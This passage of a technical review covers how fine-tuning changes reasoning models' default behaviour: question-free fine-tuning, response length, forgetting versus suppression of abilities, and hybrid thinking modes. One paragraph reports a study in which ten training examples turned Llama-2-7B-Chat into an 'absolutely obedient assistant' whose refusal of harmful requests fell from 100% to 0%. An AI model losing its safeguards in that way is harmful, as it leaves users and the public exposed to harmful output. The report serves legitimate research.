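| 7B, Bespoke-Stratos | 64.1% → 63.4% | 7,000 → 4,100 | 2.3 → 34.7 | 54.2% | 41% |
| 32B, S1.1 | 78.2% → 77.5% | 7,500 → 5,300 | 1.5 → 35.4 | 44.4% | 29% |
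| 32B, LIMO | 76.6% → 76.7% | 6,300 → 5,400 | 3.3 → 33.2 | 29.6% | 15% |

Accuracy barely changes, and responses are shorter in every row. But the headline claim that QFFT cuts response length by more than 50% depends on how the average is calculated. With the 7B model and S1.1, responses became 76.5% shorter on GSM8K, 47.2% shorter on MATH500 and 27.7% shorter on AIME 2025. These percentages average 50.5%. Averaging them gives the cut from 1,700 to 400 tokens on GSM8K more weight than the cut from 17,700 to 12,800 on AIME 2025, although the second removes nearly four times as many tokens. Adding up the tokens across the benchmarks before calculating the percentage gives a reduction of 35%. Even when the percentages are averaged, the reduction exceeds 50% in only two of the five rows.

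The token savings a developer should expect depend on the questions users ask. If nine questions resemble GSM8K for every one that resembles AIME 2025, the same 7B model would save about 50% of its tokens. If most questions are hard, it would save closer to 28%.

QFFT models with RAK scores near 35 do far better than SFT models, which scored 1.5 to 3.3, but they still choose the wrong pattern fairly often. The toy model after training, which reasons at length on half of the easy questions and 95% of the hard ones, would score about 34 on a test with 70 easy and 30 hard questions. Ordinary SFT is therefore worse than the toy calculation suggests.

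Liu and colleagues got similar results with Phi-4-mini-Instruct, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from a different family. Its RAK rose to about 33 with both S1.1 and LIMO, and its pooled savings were 30% and 27%, respectively. On three other tests with the Qwen models, QFFT's average accuracy was within 1.6 points of SFT's. QFFT also did better than SFT on MATH500 when the training data contained only ten questions with ten answers each.

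QFFT does little to shorten long reasoning once it has started, so the saving is smallest on AIME 2025. To shorten this reasoning, Liu and colleagues added a second stage for the 7B LIMO model. They sampled ten responses per question and used SimPO, which trains a model to prefer one response over another, to favour the shortest correct answer. Average length fell from 6,900 to 5,800 tokens, while accuracy went from 61.9% to 62.3%.

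Liu and colleagues published the final version of the work at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2025, and still gave a saving of more than 50% in the abstract. There appears to be no published independent replication. Liu and colleagues released four trained models, two of the data sets and the training template in June 2025, so other researchers could at least check the response lengths with little effort.

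### The noisy-data test

The two methods gave very different results on damaged training data. Liu and colleagues made three damaged versions of LIMO. In one, the reasoning ended in a wrong answer; in another, about half of each response was missing; and in the third, every question was paired with the answer to a different question. After training on the mismatched version, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 0.4% on competition mathematics with SFT and 78.6% with QFFT.

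QFFT discards the questions, so shuffling them doesn't change the text the model trains on. The 78.6% is therefore not evidence of robustness. The versions with wrong answers and missing text test robustness because they damage the part of the data that QFFT uses. Liu and colleagues report that QFFT held up on these as well.

The 0.4% is more informative. SFT on the mismatched data taught the model to give irrelevant answers, even though every response was a sound solution to some problem and could have taught it to reason well. This supports the claim that SFT teaches a connection between questions and responses, and that this connection can replace one the model already had.

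SFT on undamaged LIMO scored 76.5% in this test and 80.4% in the main comparison, apparently on the same benchmark. This gap gives some idea of the noise in such comparisons, so a difference of a point or two between methods is weak evidence that one is better.

### Results outside mathematics

Training on mathematics could damage a model's performance in other subjects, so Liu and colleagues also tested their models on GPQA and on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers subjects from law to engineering.

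| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original 7B | 40.0% | 36.4% |
| SFT on S1.1 / LIMO | 43.1% / 29.3% | 41.8% / 43.2% |
| QFFT on S1.1 / LIMO | 53.2% / 48.4% | 44.4% / 44.2% |
| Original 32B | 62.2% | 49.5% |
| SFT on S1.1 / LIMO | 64.9% / 52.4% | 60.6% / 65.3% |
| QFFT on S1.1 / LIMO | 73.6% / 73.4% | 65.7% / 67.9% |

QFFT outperforms SFT in every comparison. On the test for made-up claims, where SFT had caused a large drop, the QFFT models scored slightly higher than the original models.

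The apparent gains over the original model are less certain. When Li, Emad and colleagues tested the same Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MMLU-Pro, it scored 56.5%, higher than either of the 7B QFFT models. The low baseline of 40.0% includes a score of 11.8% on chemistry, which is only slightly better than guessing because most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options. The scoring program most likely failed to find many of the original model's answers, so part of the apparent improvement in knowledge after QFFT may come from better formatting.

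QFFT also lowers accuracy in some subjects by more than the averages show. In law, the original 7B model scored 53.0%, the LIMO model trained with SFT scored 5.5% and the one trained with QFFT scored 29.5%. The SFT score is below chance, so that model must often have failed to give a usable answer, and its score is a poor measure of how much law it still knew. QFFT avoided about half of the fall, but a loss of more than 23 points would still be unacceptable for a legal assistant. In history, the score fell from 55.0% to 50.3% with QFFT and to 12.0% with SFT.

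### Mixing short and long answers

Given the toy calculation, another possible remedy is to include easy questions with short answers. Liu and colleagues call this difficulty-adaptive distillation and used it as a baseline. (Distillation means training one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher.) They paired 850 questions that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could not solve with long answers from DeepSeek-R1, and 850 easy questions with short answers from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct.

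| 7B model | Accuracy | Tokens, GSM8K | Tokens, AIME 2025 | Tokens, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on LIMO | 61.8% | 1,800 | 17,800 | 8,500 |
| Difficulty-adaptive distillation | 62.5% | 900 | 17,700 | 7,800 |
| QFFT on LIMO | 61.9% | 700 | 15,600 | 6,900 |

Mixing achieved most of QFFT's reduction in tokens on easy questions and almost none of it on the hardest. It also gave the highest accuracy, although by less than a point. The comparison isn't quite fair because, according to the appendix, the mixture's hard questions came from S1.1, while the other two rows use LIMO. The mixture looks worse against the 7B QFFT model trained on S1.1, which averaged 5,300 tokens and 62.8% accuracy. Liu and colleagues give no RAK score for the mixed model, so it's unclear how well it matched its reasoning to the question.

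*NaturalThoughts* got better results with a mixture. The training data contained DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning for questions on which R1 disagreed with a model that reasons briefly, and only R1's final answer for the rest. About 36% of the examples had full reasoning. When told not to think, the student trained on this mixture averaged 799 tokens, compared with 5,134 for the student trained on full reasoning alone. When told to think, it scored 38.9%, compared with 37.6%. The standard errors were 0.6 to 0.7 points, so the gain could be chance, but there is no sign that the short examples harmed the long reasoning. Choosing the short examples at random shortened responses by a similar amount, with somewhat lower accuracy.

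Yu and colleagues trained the student on both a long and a short answer to every question. The long answers came from S1.1, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct rewrote them into shorter ones that kept the main steps. They made fewer passes through the data so that the student saw as many examples in total as with plain SFT. The average response of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct fell from 25,928 characters to 13,581, and accuracy on MATH500 rose from 92.4% to 94.6%. *Concise Reasoning, Big Gains* (2025) describes a related method, in which a model judges whether a question is easy, medium or hard and then shortens the long answer accordingly.

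None of these mixtures strictly preserves the original default. The short answers come from another model, so the student learns a new short pattern, which may differ from its old one in style, layout or caution. The average of 13,581 characters is still eight times what Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote before training. The training prompts in *NaturalThoughts* and in Yu and colleagues' experiments also stated which kind of answer to give, much like the marker in a hybrid model. At test time, Yu and colleagues asked for an intermediate amount of thinking. Their results therefore show how well a model follows such instructions, and are weaker evidence about what it does on ordinary prompts.

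### The teacher's habits

When SFT replaces a default, the new default resembles the teacher's way of reasoning in some detail. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (Li, Xi and colleagues, 2026) compared two teachers, a later version of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. Both answered the same set of about 500,000 mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only long answers that reached the correct result. They trained four student models on each teacher's remaining answers and averaged the students' accuracy over five mathematics tests.

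| Student | Taught by DeepSeek-R1 | Taught by gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5% | 76.3% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 29.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4% | 62.7% |

The students fitted DeepSeek-R1's answers better, with a final training loss of 0.2–0.3 compared with about 0.6, yet they performed worse. The loss seems to be lower because DeepSeek-R1's answers contain more routine tokens, such as simple arithmetic, which are easy to predict. A developer who picked the data with the lowest loss would have picked the worse teacher. Longer training and a higher limit on response length did not close the performance gap.

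To find how the answers differed, the researchers had a language model label each step. In DeepSeek-R1's answers, 33.3% of steps proposed a new idea or approach and 62.0% developed the current one, compared with 22.5% and 74.6% for gpt-oss-120b. DeepSeek-R1 also followed one proposal directly with another 53% of the time, compared with 34% for gpt-oss-120b, so it often abandoned an idea without working it out.

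Qwen3-8B picked up DeepSeek-R1's tendency to move straight from one proposal to another. On new competition problems, the version trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1 was 12% more likely to do this than the version trained on answers from gpt-oss-120b. It sometimes returned to ideas that it had already found did not work.

Two further experiments suggest that the branching itself does harm. In the first, deleting a random 10% of the steps from every training answer hurt the students of gpt-oss-120b considerably more than those of DeepSeek-R1, as one would expect if many of DeepSeek-R1's steps were dispensable. The second removed the DeepSeek-R1 answers with the largest share of steps containing words such as "perhaps", "another" and "alternatively". Training Qwen3-8B on the half of the data with the fewest such steps raised its average accuracy from 57.4% to 59.6%, while training it on the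 same amount of data with the most such steps lowered it to 56.2%.

Length does not explain these results. When the researchers removed the longest 20% of answers instead, Qwen3-8B fell to 54.5% and Qwen2.5-7B fell from 49.5% to 44.4%. A developer who wants less wandering in the new pattern should filter examples by branching rather than simply discard the long ones.

The ranking of teachers doesn't hold everywhere. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model improved more on physics problems when trained on answers from Qwen3-30B-A3B than on answers from gpt-oss-120b. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b tends to repeat sentences and whole paragraphs, and that students trained on such answers can repeat themselves endlessly.

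Students can pick up these habits even when the training has the opposite aim. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) describes an attempt to teach a model to stop reasoning after 20,000 tokens. The developers trained it in the ordinary way on examples of long reasoning that ended at that point. On GPQA, the share of responses that ran too long rose from 18.2% to 49.6%. Each example contained one marker that ended the reasoning and thousands of tokens that prolonged it, including openings such as "Alternatively". The model learned to produce those openings more often. The developers then tried leaving the reasoning out of the loss, so that the model would learn when to stop without learning to imitate the reasoning itself.

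## Telling a lost ability from a changed default

When a model no longer reasons briefly after further training, the remedy depends on whether the training erased that ability or only suppressed it. A different prompt or a few examples may bring back a suppressed ability, but the model has to relearn an erased one, which takes more data and training. Benchmark scores rarely show which has happened, because they fall in either case.

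### Suppression as a wrong guess about the task

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan gave an early account of suppression in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2023). They proposed that a model's response depends on which task the prompt seems to set and on how well the model can do that task. One can write the idea as

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_T p(T \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, T)$$

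where *T* runs over possible tasks. On this account, fine-tuning mostly shifts $p(T \mid x)$ towards the tasks in the training data and does much less to $p(y \mid x, T)$, the model's way of doing each task.

The effect could be large. Suppose a model treats a simple sum as an everyday question with probability 0.95 and as a competition problem with probability 0.05. It answers everyday questions briefly 98% of the time and competition problems briefly 5% of the time, so about 93% of its answers to simple sums are brief. If training on competition problems cuts the probability of treating a simple sum as an everyday question to 0.10, brief answers fall to about 14%, although the model handles each kind of question as before.

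Their test, conjugate prompting, makes a prompt look less like the fine-tuning data while still requiring the same ability. For example, a researcher can translate an English question into another language, run the model and translate the answer back. This recovered several abilities that fine-tuning seemed to have removed, including learning a task from examples in the prompt.

The test can easily fail for reasons other than a lost ability. When *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) tried translated prompts on a test of social common sense, every version of Llama-2 13B scored at or near chance, including versions that could solve the English questions. Instruction tuning can't explain the base model's failure, because the base model had none.

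### Spurious forgetting

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that when a model's performance falls, it has often lost "task alignment", the ability to apply what it knows to a given task, but kept the knowledge itself. In one case, they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that recast it as an absolutely obedient assistant, and its score for resisting harmful requests fell from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten harmful requests, paired with refusals it had written before its score fell, brought the score back to about 99%.

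This recovery is not conclusive, because the score counts only harmful requests. A model that had learned from ten examples to refuse everything would also score well.

Their second experiment is more convincing. They trained a new model on statements giving the birthdays, universities and other details of 100,000 invented people, and then trained it to answer questions about those details. Next, they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions dropped from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. To find out whether the facts were gone, they took copies of the model at different points, retrained each on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Nobody can deduce an invented person's birthday from someone else's, so correct answers had to come from knowledge the model had kept. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and copies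 from the end of training still scored 96%.

The weight changes fit this reading. During those first 150 steps, the weights moved in nearly the same space as when the model learned to answer the old questions, which suggests that the new training was undoing those earlier changes. Later changes went in a different direction, especially in the layers nearest the input.

### The case for replacement

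*Scalpel vs. Hammer* (Rajani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) argues the opposing view, that SFT does replace old abilities. It compares SFT with GRPO, a kind of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each question and training favours the better ones. Both runs started from OLMo-2-7B-Instruct and used the same 91,000 school-level mathematics questions. The model learned from its own answers with GRPO and from DeepSeek-R1's answers with SFT.

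| Test | Original | GRPO | SFT, one pass | SFT, three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 35% | 40% | 32% | 42% |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 80% | 78% | 73% | 56% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 27% | 28% | 25% | 25% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 62% | 59% | 57% | 58% |
| IFEval (following every instruction in a prompt) | 68% | 47% | 22% | 33% |

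After three passes, SFT had raised the MATH-500 score slightly more than GRPO had, but lowered the GSM8K and IFEval scores far more. The KL divergence between the original and the tuned model also rose early under SFT and levelled off much higher than under GRPO. Rajani and colleagues conclude that GRPO amplifies abilities the model already has, while SFT replaces old abilities with new ones, though they call their evidence preliminary.

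The difference in learning rates weakens the comparison. SFT needed a rate of about 0.00005 and GRPO about 0.000001, a ratio of 50. The relative changes to the weight matrices were about 0.04 to 0.07 under SFT and 0.001 to 0.0014 under GRPO, a ratio of roughly 40 to 50. With common optimisers such as Adam, step size depends mainly on the learning rate, so the learning rates alone could explain why SFT changed the weights more. GRPO's 21-point fall on IFEval also fits poorly with the description of GRPO as a scalpel.

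The scores also don't show that the old abilities are gone. Three passes of SFT made the model better at competition mathematics and much worse at grade-school mathematics. It is unlikely to have lost grade-school arithmetic while improving at competition problems, so a change in how it responds to the test's format seems more likely. Its IFEval score also suggests this, because it was higher after three passes than after one, although the extra training contained only mathematics. Zheng and colleagues saw similar rebounds in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose accuracy on some tasks fell to zero and recovered as it trained on others.

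Rajani and colleagues tested one way that SFT might erase knowledge. Earlier research had linked factual recall to certain middle-layer weights, which SFT had changed a good deal, so they repeated the training with those weights frozen. The MMLU score was 57% with freezing and 58% without, which gives no sign that changes to those weights caused the loss. The GPQA Diamond score rose to 36%, which they consider promising but inconclusive.

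### Reused and suppressed features

Researchers can also look for the old behaviour inside the model. A crosscoder is a small network that describes the internal activity of two models using one shared list of features, each of which ideally corresponds to something recognisable, such as checking a result. For every feature it learns one set of weights for rebuilding the original model's activity and another for the tuned model's. If the sizes of these sets are $w_O$ and $w_T$, then the ratio

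$$\frac{w_T}{w_O + w_T}$$

is about 0.5 for a feature that both models use, near 0 for one found only in the original and near 1 for one found only in the tuned model.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models*, a crosscoder study from 2025, found that SFT on chain-of-thought data repurposes features shared by the base and finetuned models for reasoning, and suppresses features found only in the base model. The researchers blocked the training updates to one group of features at a time. The model did not learn to reason at all when they blocked updates to the shared features, but it still learned when they blocked updates to the base-only features. Suppressing the old features was therefore unnecessary for learning the new pattern, so it may be possible to keep both.

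The study concludes that SFT reuses reasoning abilities that the base model already had. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Mechanisms in Base Models* supports this for one behaviour, backtracking in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The researchers found a direction in the activations of the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and adding it to the distilled model's activations made the distilled model backtrack.

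Other studies found that training added more new features or mechanisms. Venhoff and colleagues, who could recover little of the gap between base and SFT-trained models, concluded that SFT installs new mechanisms. Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, found reasoning features in distilled Qwen models that the originals lacked. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B with both SFT and reinforcement learning on the same data. Most features were shared in every comparison, but SFT added many new ones and dropped a fair number of old ones, while reinforcement learning added and dropped few. Consistent with this, Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of common sense fell from 77.6% to 30.1% after SFT, but only to 76.1% after reinforcement learning.

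Counts of "new" features can be too high, however. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) examined a version of Gemma-2-2b fine-tuned on medical text. A standard crosscoder labelled 246 features as exclusive to the tuned model, but 235 of them were shared by both models. A crosscoder that limited the number of active features differently made no such errors. Shi and colleagues limited active features with the standard kind of penalty, so their count of new features is probably too high. Their comparison of the two training methods is more reliable, because they measured both in the same way.

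Even a correct count would not show that an ability is gone, because a feature that no longer activates in the tuned model on the test prompts could still activate on others.

### Fast suppression, slow erasure

Fine-tuning may change a model's default first and remove the ability only later. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small networks of 12.6 million parameters on an artificial language in which each symbol could be written in several equivalent ways. They then fine-tuned the networks on text that used only half of these variants. The networks soon produced almost none of the missing variants, but still represented them internally as equivalent to the others. Those representations broke down only after orders of magnitude more training.

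The learning rate affects the two processes differently. With Adam, each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, *η*. The push to drop the missing variants is consistent, so after *t* steps it has moved the weight by about *ηt*. Erasure seems to come from random variation between batches, which partly cancels out and moves the weight by only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The number of steps needed for a given movement is therefore

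$$t_{\text{suppress}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{erase}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta^2}$$

Raising the learning rate tenfold makes suppression come ten times sooner and erasure a hundred times sooner. Luo and colleagues confirmed this pattern across a tenfold range of learning rates. By the same scaling, ten times as many steps at a tenth of the learning rate would produce the same consistent movement with about a third of the random drift.

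Protecting an ability is not enough to make a model keep using it by default. In another of their experiments, pulling the weights towards their original values preserved the representations, but the networks dropped the missing variants as quickly as before.

Luo and colleagues found the same order of events in a model of about 34 million parameters, trained first on English and French and then on English alone. Well before step 100, the model stopped writing French, and its representations of French deteriorated only after that. In Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned on particular styles of code formatting, the gap between the two changes appeared only in some cases. Nobody has established how much training it takes to erase a reasoning pattern from a model with 7 or 32 billion parameters.

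Suppression is a better first guess than erasure after a short run, such as a few passes over a thousand examples. The spurious-forgetting experiments support it directly because they recovered abilities that seemed lost, which *Scalpel vs. Hammer* did not try to do. When a reasoning model has stopped reasoning on many prompts, high accuracy in the traces it still produces also suggests suppression. Erasure becomes more plausible after long training at a high learning rate, and a model's limited capacity may make some real loss unavoidable.

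### Four tests, from cheapest to most expensive

The first three tests leave the weights unchanged. The developer should also run them on the original model to learn what a successful result looks like.

A developer can test whether the model still has the old behaviour by asking for it directly ("solve this in two or three lines, without checking") or by rewording the question so that it looks less like the training data. If the model then reasons briefly and about as accurately as the original model did, it has kept the ability and only its default has changed.

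If the model ignores the request, the cause may be poor instruction following. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models with 21 to 36 billion parameters (about 4 billion active at a time) to reason in Greek when the question is in Greek. The models reasoned in the language of the question about 98% of the time, so they could still reason in English. But when explicitly told to think in English, they did so less than half the time.

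**The developer can prefill the first words of the response**, ideally copying them from the original model's recorded answer, and let the tuned model continue. Only the text after the prefill should count as evidence. If the opening has a probability of 0.002 and the rest, given that opening, has a probability of 0.5, the model produces the full response once in a thousand tries without a prefill and half the time with one. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) traces spurious forgetting to these first few tokens. If the model continues in the old pattern, it has kept the ability and lost only the habit of starting that way.

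If the model returns to the new pattern, its continuation may still be informative. Luo and colleagues gave their small networks the first half of a sequence, written partly in variants missing from the fine-tuning text. The networks continued almost entirely in the variants that the text had kept, even while their representations of the missing ones were intact. The continuation usually fitted the first half at that stage, but often did not much later, after the representations had broken down. A tuned model that follows a brief opening with a long but relevant check has probably kept more of its original ability than one whose continuation ignores the opening.

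**Sample many times.** If the old behaviour has probability *p* on an ordinary prompt, the chance of seeing it at least once in *k* responses is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If *p* is 1%, the chance of seeing the old pattern at least once is 63% in 100 responses and 95% in 300. Finding some complete examples shows that the model can still produce the pattern, and their frequency measures how deeply training has suppressed it. The developer should look for the pattern itself, because some correct answers will turn up by luck in any large sample. Finding no examples in 300 responses shows only that *p* is probably below 1%, and the model can still have the ability intact at that rate.

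The last test is **brief retraining**. The developer trains a copy of the tuned model on a few examples of the old behaviour, preferably written by the original model, and tests it on new questions. This resembles the simplest repair, but its purpose is to see how quickly the behaviour returns. Fast recovery suggests suppression only if a model that never had the behaviour would learn it more slowly. Training the same copy on an unfamiliar pattern of similar difficulty gives a rough comparison. Almost any model can learn to write short answers from a few examples, so the developer should check whether accurate brief reasoning has returned, especially on questions that the original could solve briefly.

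Slow recovery is harder to interpret. In a single run, Luo and colleagues found that relearning began to slow while the representations were still intact, because continued training made the missing variants less and less probable. The networks still relearned all but the simplest rules faster than an untrained network learned them, and this advantage largely disappeared once the representations were gone.

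Random variation between training runs can also make the results misleading. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, and got scores of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. A developer should repeat the retraining with several seeds. If the old behaviour fails all four tests and the model relearns it no faster than it learns the unfamiliar pattern, the developer should plan to teach it again from the start.

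## Training a model to keep two modes and switch between them

A developer can avoid some of this repair work by training the model to use each reasoning pattern under a different condition. A hybrid model has a marker for each pattern, so there is less conflict over which pattern a given prompt should produce. Question-free fine-tuning uses no marker and leaves the choice of pattern to the model.

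### Why both modes need examples

The toy calculation for easy and hard questions also applies to markers, if *b* affects every prompt and *w* affects only prompts with a marker for long reasoning. Training only on marked prompts with long answers would again make the model reason at length on half of the unmarked prompts. Adding unmarked prompts with short answers would keep that share at about 5%.

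A hybrid model's default is what it does when the prompt contains no marker. A developer who wants to keep short reasoning as the default should therefore mark the long examples and leave at least some of the short ones unmarked. Alibaba's Qwen team did the reverse with Qwen3, which uses its thinking mode unless the prompt turns it off.

### How Qwen3 learned two modes

According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Qwen trained its flagship models in four stages:

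1. SFT on long reasoning, with as few examples and training steps as possible.
2. Reinforcement learning on 3,995 challenging problems with checkable answers.
3. "Thinking mode fusion", which is SFT on a mixture of thinking and non-thinking examples.
4. Reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task, including instruction following.

The model therefore became good at reasoning before it learned to answer without it. In the third stage, a thinking example has a flag for thinking in the user's message, and the response gives a block of reasoning and then the answer. A non-thinking example has the opposite flag, and its response begins with an empty thinking block. Qwen left the flag out of some thinking examples, which made thinking the default. It also inserted several flags at random in longer conversations and trained the model to follow the last one.

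The empty block keeps the format the same in both modes and gives the developer a second, firmer switch. The chat template can write the empty block itself, so that the model starts generating after the point where its reasoning would have gone. (In training data that contains no full blocks, empty ones can teach a reasoning model to stop reasoning.)

Qwen also tried to preserve the model's reasoning during fusion. It generated the thinking examples by having the second-stage model answer questions from the first stage, and kept only responses that passed a check. These examples were therefore close to what the model already produced. The non-thinking examples covered a wide range of tasks, including coding, translation and role-play.

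The model can answer from unfinished reasoning, although it was not trained to do so. When software cuts the reasoning off at a length chosen by the user and inserts a sentence saying that it is time to answer, the model answers based on its reasoning so far.

As *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* explains, the smaller Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, learned both modes from the flagships through SFT and on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher's probabilities guide the training. This took only a tenth of the computing time. Qwen3-8B, which most studies of leakage use, therefore never went through the fusion stage itself, so its faults are only indirect evidence about fusion.

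### How well the switch works

*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* compared Qwen3-8B with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has no thinking mode. Each cell gives accuracy, average tokens per response and total reflection words across all responses.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B, non-thinking | Qwen3-8B, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 59.9%, 703, 0 | 82.9%, 958, 646 | 92.8%, 4,384, 83,703 |
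| AIME 2024 | 6.7%, 1,729, 0 | 24.0%, 4,062, 184 | 63.3%, 11,394, 12,184 |
| GPQA | 30.2%, 775, 0 | 47.9%, 1,365, 616 | 59.1%, 7,451, 66,152 |

The switch greatly reduces reflection, but the non-thinking mode still produces some reflection words, whereas the ordinary model produces none. The totals make this leakage look larger than it is because they appear to cover ten responses per question. On that basis, Qwen3-8B wrote about one reflection word for every eight non-thinking responses on MATH500, compared with 17 per response in thinking mode. On AIME 2024, the non-thinking rate was higher, at about 0.6 per response.

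The comparison is also between two generations of model, so Qwen3-8B may write longer and better answers for reasons unrelated to leakage. The baseline is uncertain too, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scores 59.9% on MATH500 in this comparison but about 75% elsewhere in the same study.

A second comparison removes the difference between generations by using one base model. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base on 80,000 examples that were all thinking, all non-thinking or a mixture of the two. On MATH500, the mixed model scored 86.1% in thinking mode, about as good as the 86.7% of the model trained only on thinking examples. In non-thinking mode, it averaged 2,971 tokens and about 13 reflection words per response, while the model trained only on non-thinking examples averaged 430 tokens and used no reflection words. The leaked reasoning was useful, since the mixed model scored 77.4% in non-thinking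 mode, compared with 53.1% for the model trained only on non-thinking examples.

### Data scale, pairing, ratio and order

The researchers then varied the training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. The thinking examples were mathematics solutions by DeepSeek-R1, and the direct answers came from NuminaMath, a public collection. In "paired" data, each question appears twice, once with each kind of answer. "Mixed" training shuffles all the examples together, while two-phase training uses thinking examples first and the mixture afterwards, as Qwen did. The table shows the Qwen model's average tokens per response on MATH500 in non-thinking mode, with accuracy in brackets. Before training, the model averaged 608 tokens and scored 75.0%.

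| Examples | Mixed, paired | Mixed, unpaired | Two-phase, paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2,214 (60.1%) | 1,597 (54.3%) | 870 (47.3%) |
| 40,000 | 1,437 (62.1%) | 942 (61.8%) | 798 (43.5%) |
| 80,000 | 1,085 (63.2%) | 884 (56.1%) | 639 (51.9%) |
| 140,000 | 775 (63.9%) | not tested | 585 (63.6%) |

More data shortened the non-thinking responses a good deal without lowering accuracy, but the effect was much weaker outside mathematics. On GPQA's science questions, the non-thinking mode averaged 977 tokens before training, 5,503 after 20,000 examples and 4,583 after 140,000. The Llama model's average on GPQA fell to 987 tokens with 80,000 examples, then rose to 3,352 with 140,000. A switch learned on mathematics may fail on other subjects, so the training data should cover every subject in which the developer expects the switch to work.

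Unpaired data also shortened the Qwen model's responses by 19–34%, but it lowered accuracy by 6 or 7 points in two of the three comparisons. It barely changed the length of the Llama model's responses. Unpaired data requires more questions for the same number of examples, so a developer with a fixed stock of questions has to choose between avoiding pairs and having more examples.

The ratio of non-thinking to thinking examples also matters. With 80,000 examples in total, moving from roughly equal numbers to twice as many non-thinking examples cut the Qwen model's non-thinking responses on MATH500 from 1,085 to 761 tokens and raised their accuracy to 66.8%. Using four times as many brought no further benefit.

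Increasing the ratio of non-thinking to thinking examples lowered the thinking mode's accuracy on harder problems. On AIME 2024, the Qwen model's thinking accuracy fell from 27.7% with equal numbers of each to 20.6% with four times as many non-thinking examples, and the Llama model's fell from 20.3% to 5.3%. The researchers describe the thinking mode as largely unaffected by the ratio, which is roughly true for the Qwen model on MATH500. With a fixed total, each added non-thinking example replaces a thinking example. Adding non-thinking examples while keeping all the thinking ones would avoid that loss.

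Two-phase training produced the shortest responses from the Qwen model at every scale. With fewer than 140,000 examples, it also lowered accuracy by 11 to 19 points. With the Llama model at 140,000 examples, it shortened responses by only about 50 tokens and lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 50.8%. The researchers suggest that long reasoning examples dominate the training signal when all the data is mixed, and that teaching the model to reason first lets the second phase focus on teaching it to switch modes. They say they have not tested this explanation.

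None of these runs restored the Qwen model's non-thinking accuracy on MATH500 to the 75% it had before training. As with the earlier mixtures, the short answers came from a source other than the original model, so it would make more sense to collect them from that model.

### The combined recipe

The recommended recipe uses 140,000 paired examples in two phases. Compared with mixed training on 80,000, it cut non-thinking length on MATH500 from 1,085 to 585 tokens and reflection words from 5,917 to 522, with accuracy almost unchanged in both modes. These figures don't separate the effect of using more examples from the effect of training in two phases. The extra examples save 310 tokens under mixed training but only 54 under two-phase training.

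Reflection counts also seem to vary between evaluations. A separate evaluation of the recipe on the same base model counted 1,535 reflection words, about three times as many, although the average length was nearly the same. A change of a few hundred reflection words is therefore weak evidence that the model's behaviour has changed.

The results are less encouraging on MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science and mathematics questions. After mixed training, the model's non-thinking responses were 81.0% accurate and averaged 2,014 tokens. The recipe cut the length to 956 tokens, but accuracy fell to 60.6%, below the original model's 66.3%. Much of the accuracy after mixed training apparently came from reasoning that had leaked into the non-thinking mode. A developer who removes leakage should expect some scores to fall, and should compare them with the scores for the original model's short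 answers rather than with the leaking model's scores.

### Separate weights for each mode

Mixed and two-phase training both store the two modes in the same weights. *Path-Lock Expert* gives each mode some weights of its own. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Path-Lock Expert makes two copies of every feed-forward part, one for thinking and one for non-thinking, and the last flag in the prompt determines which copy the model uses for the whole response. During training, each example changes only the shared parts and the copy for its own mode.

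The combined model has about 1.67 times as many parameters as the original. It uses more memory but needs no more computation per token, because only one copy runs at a time.

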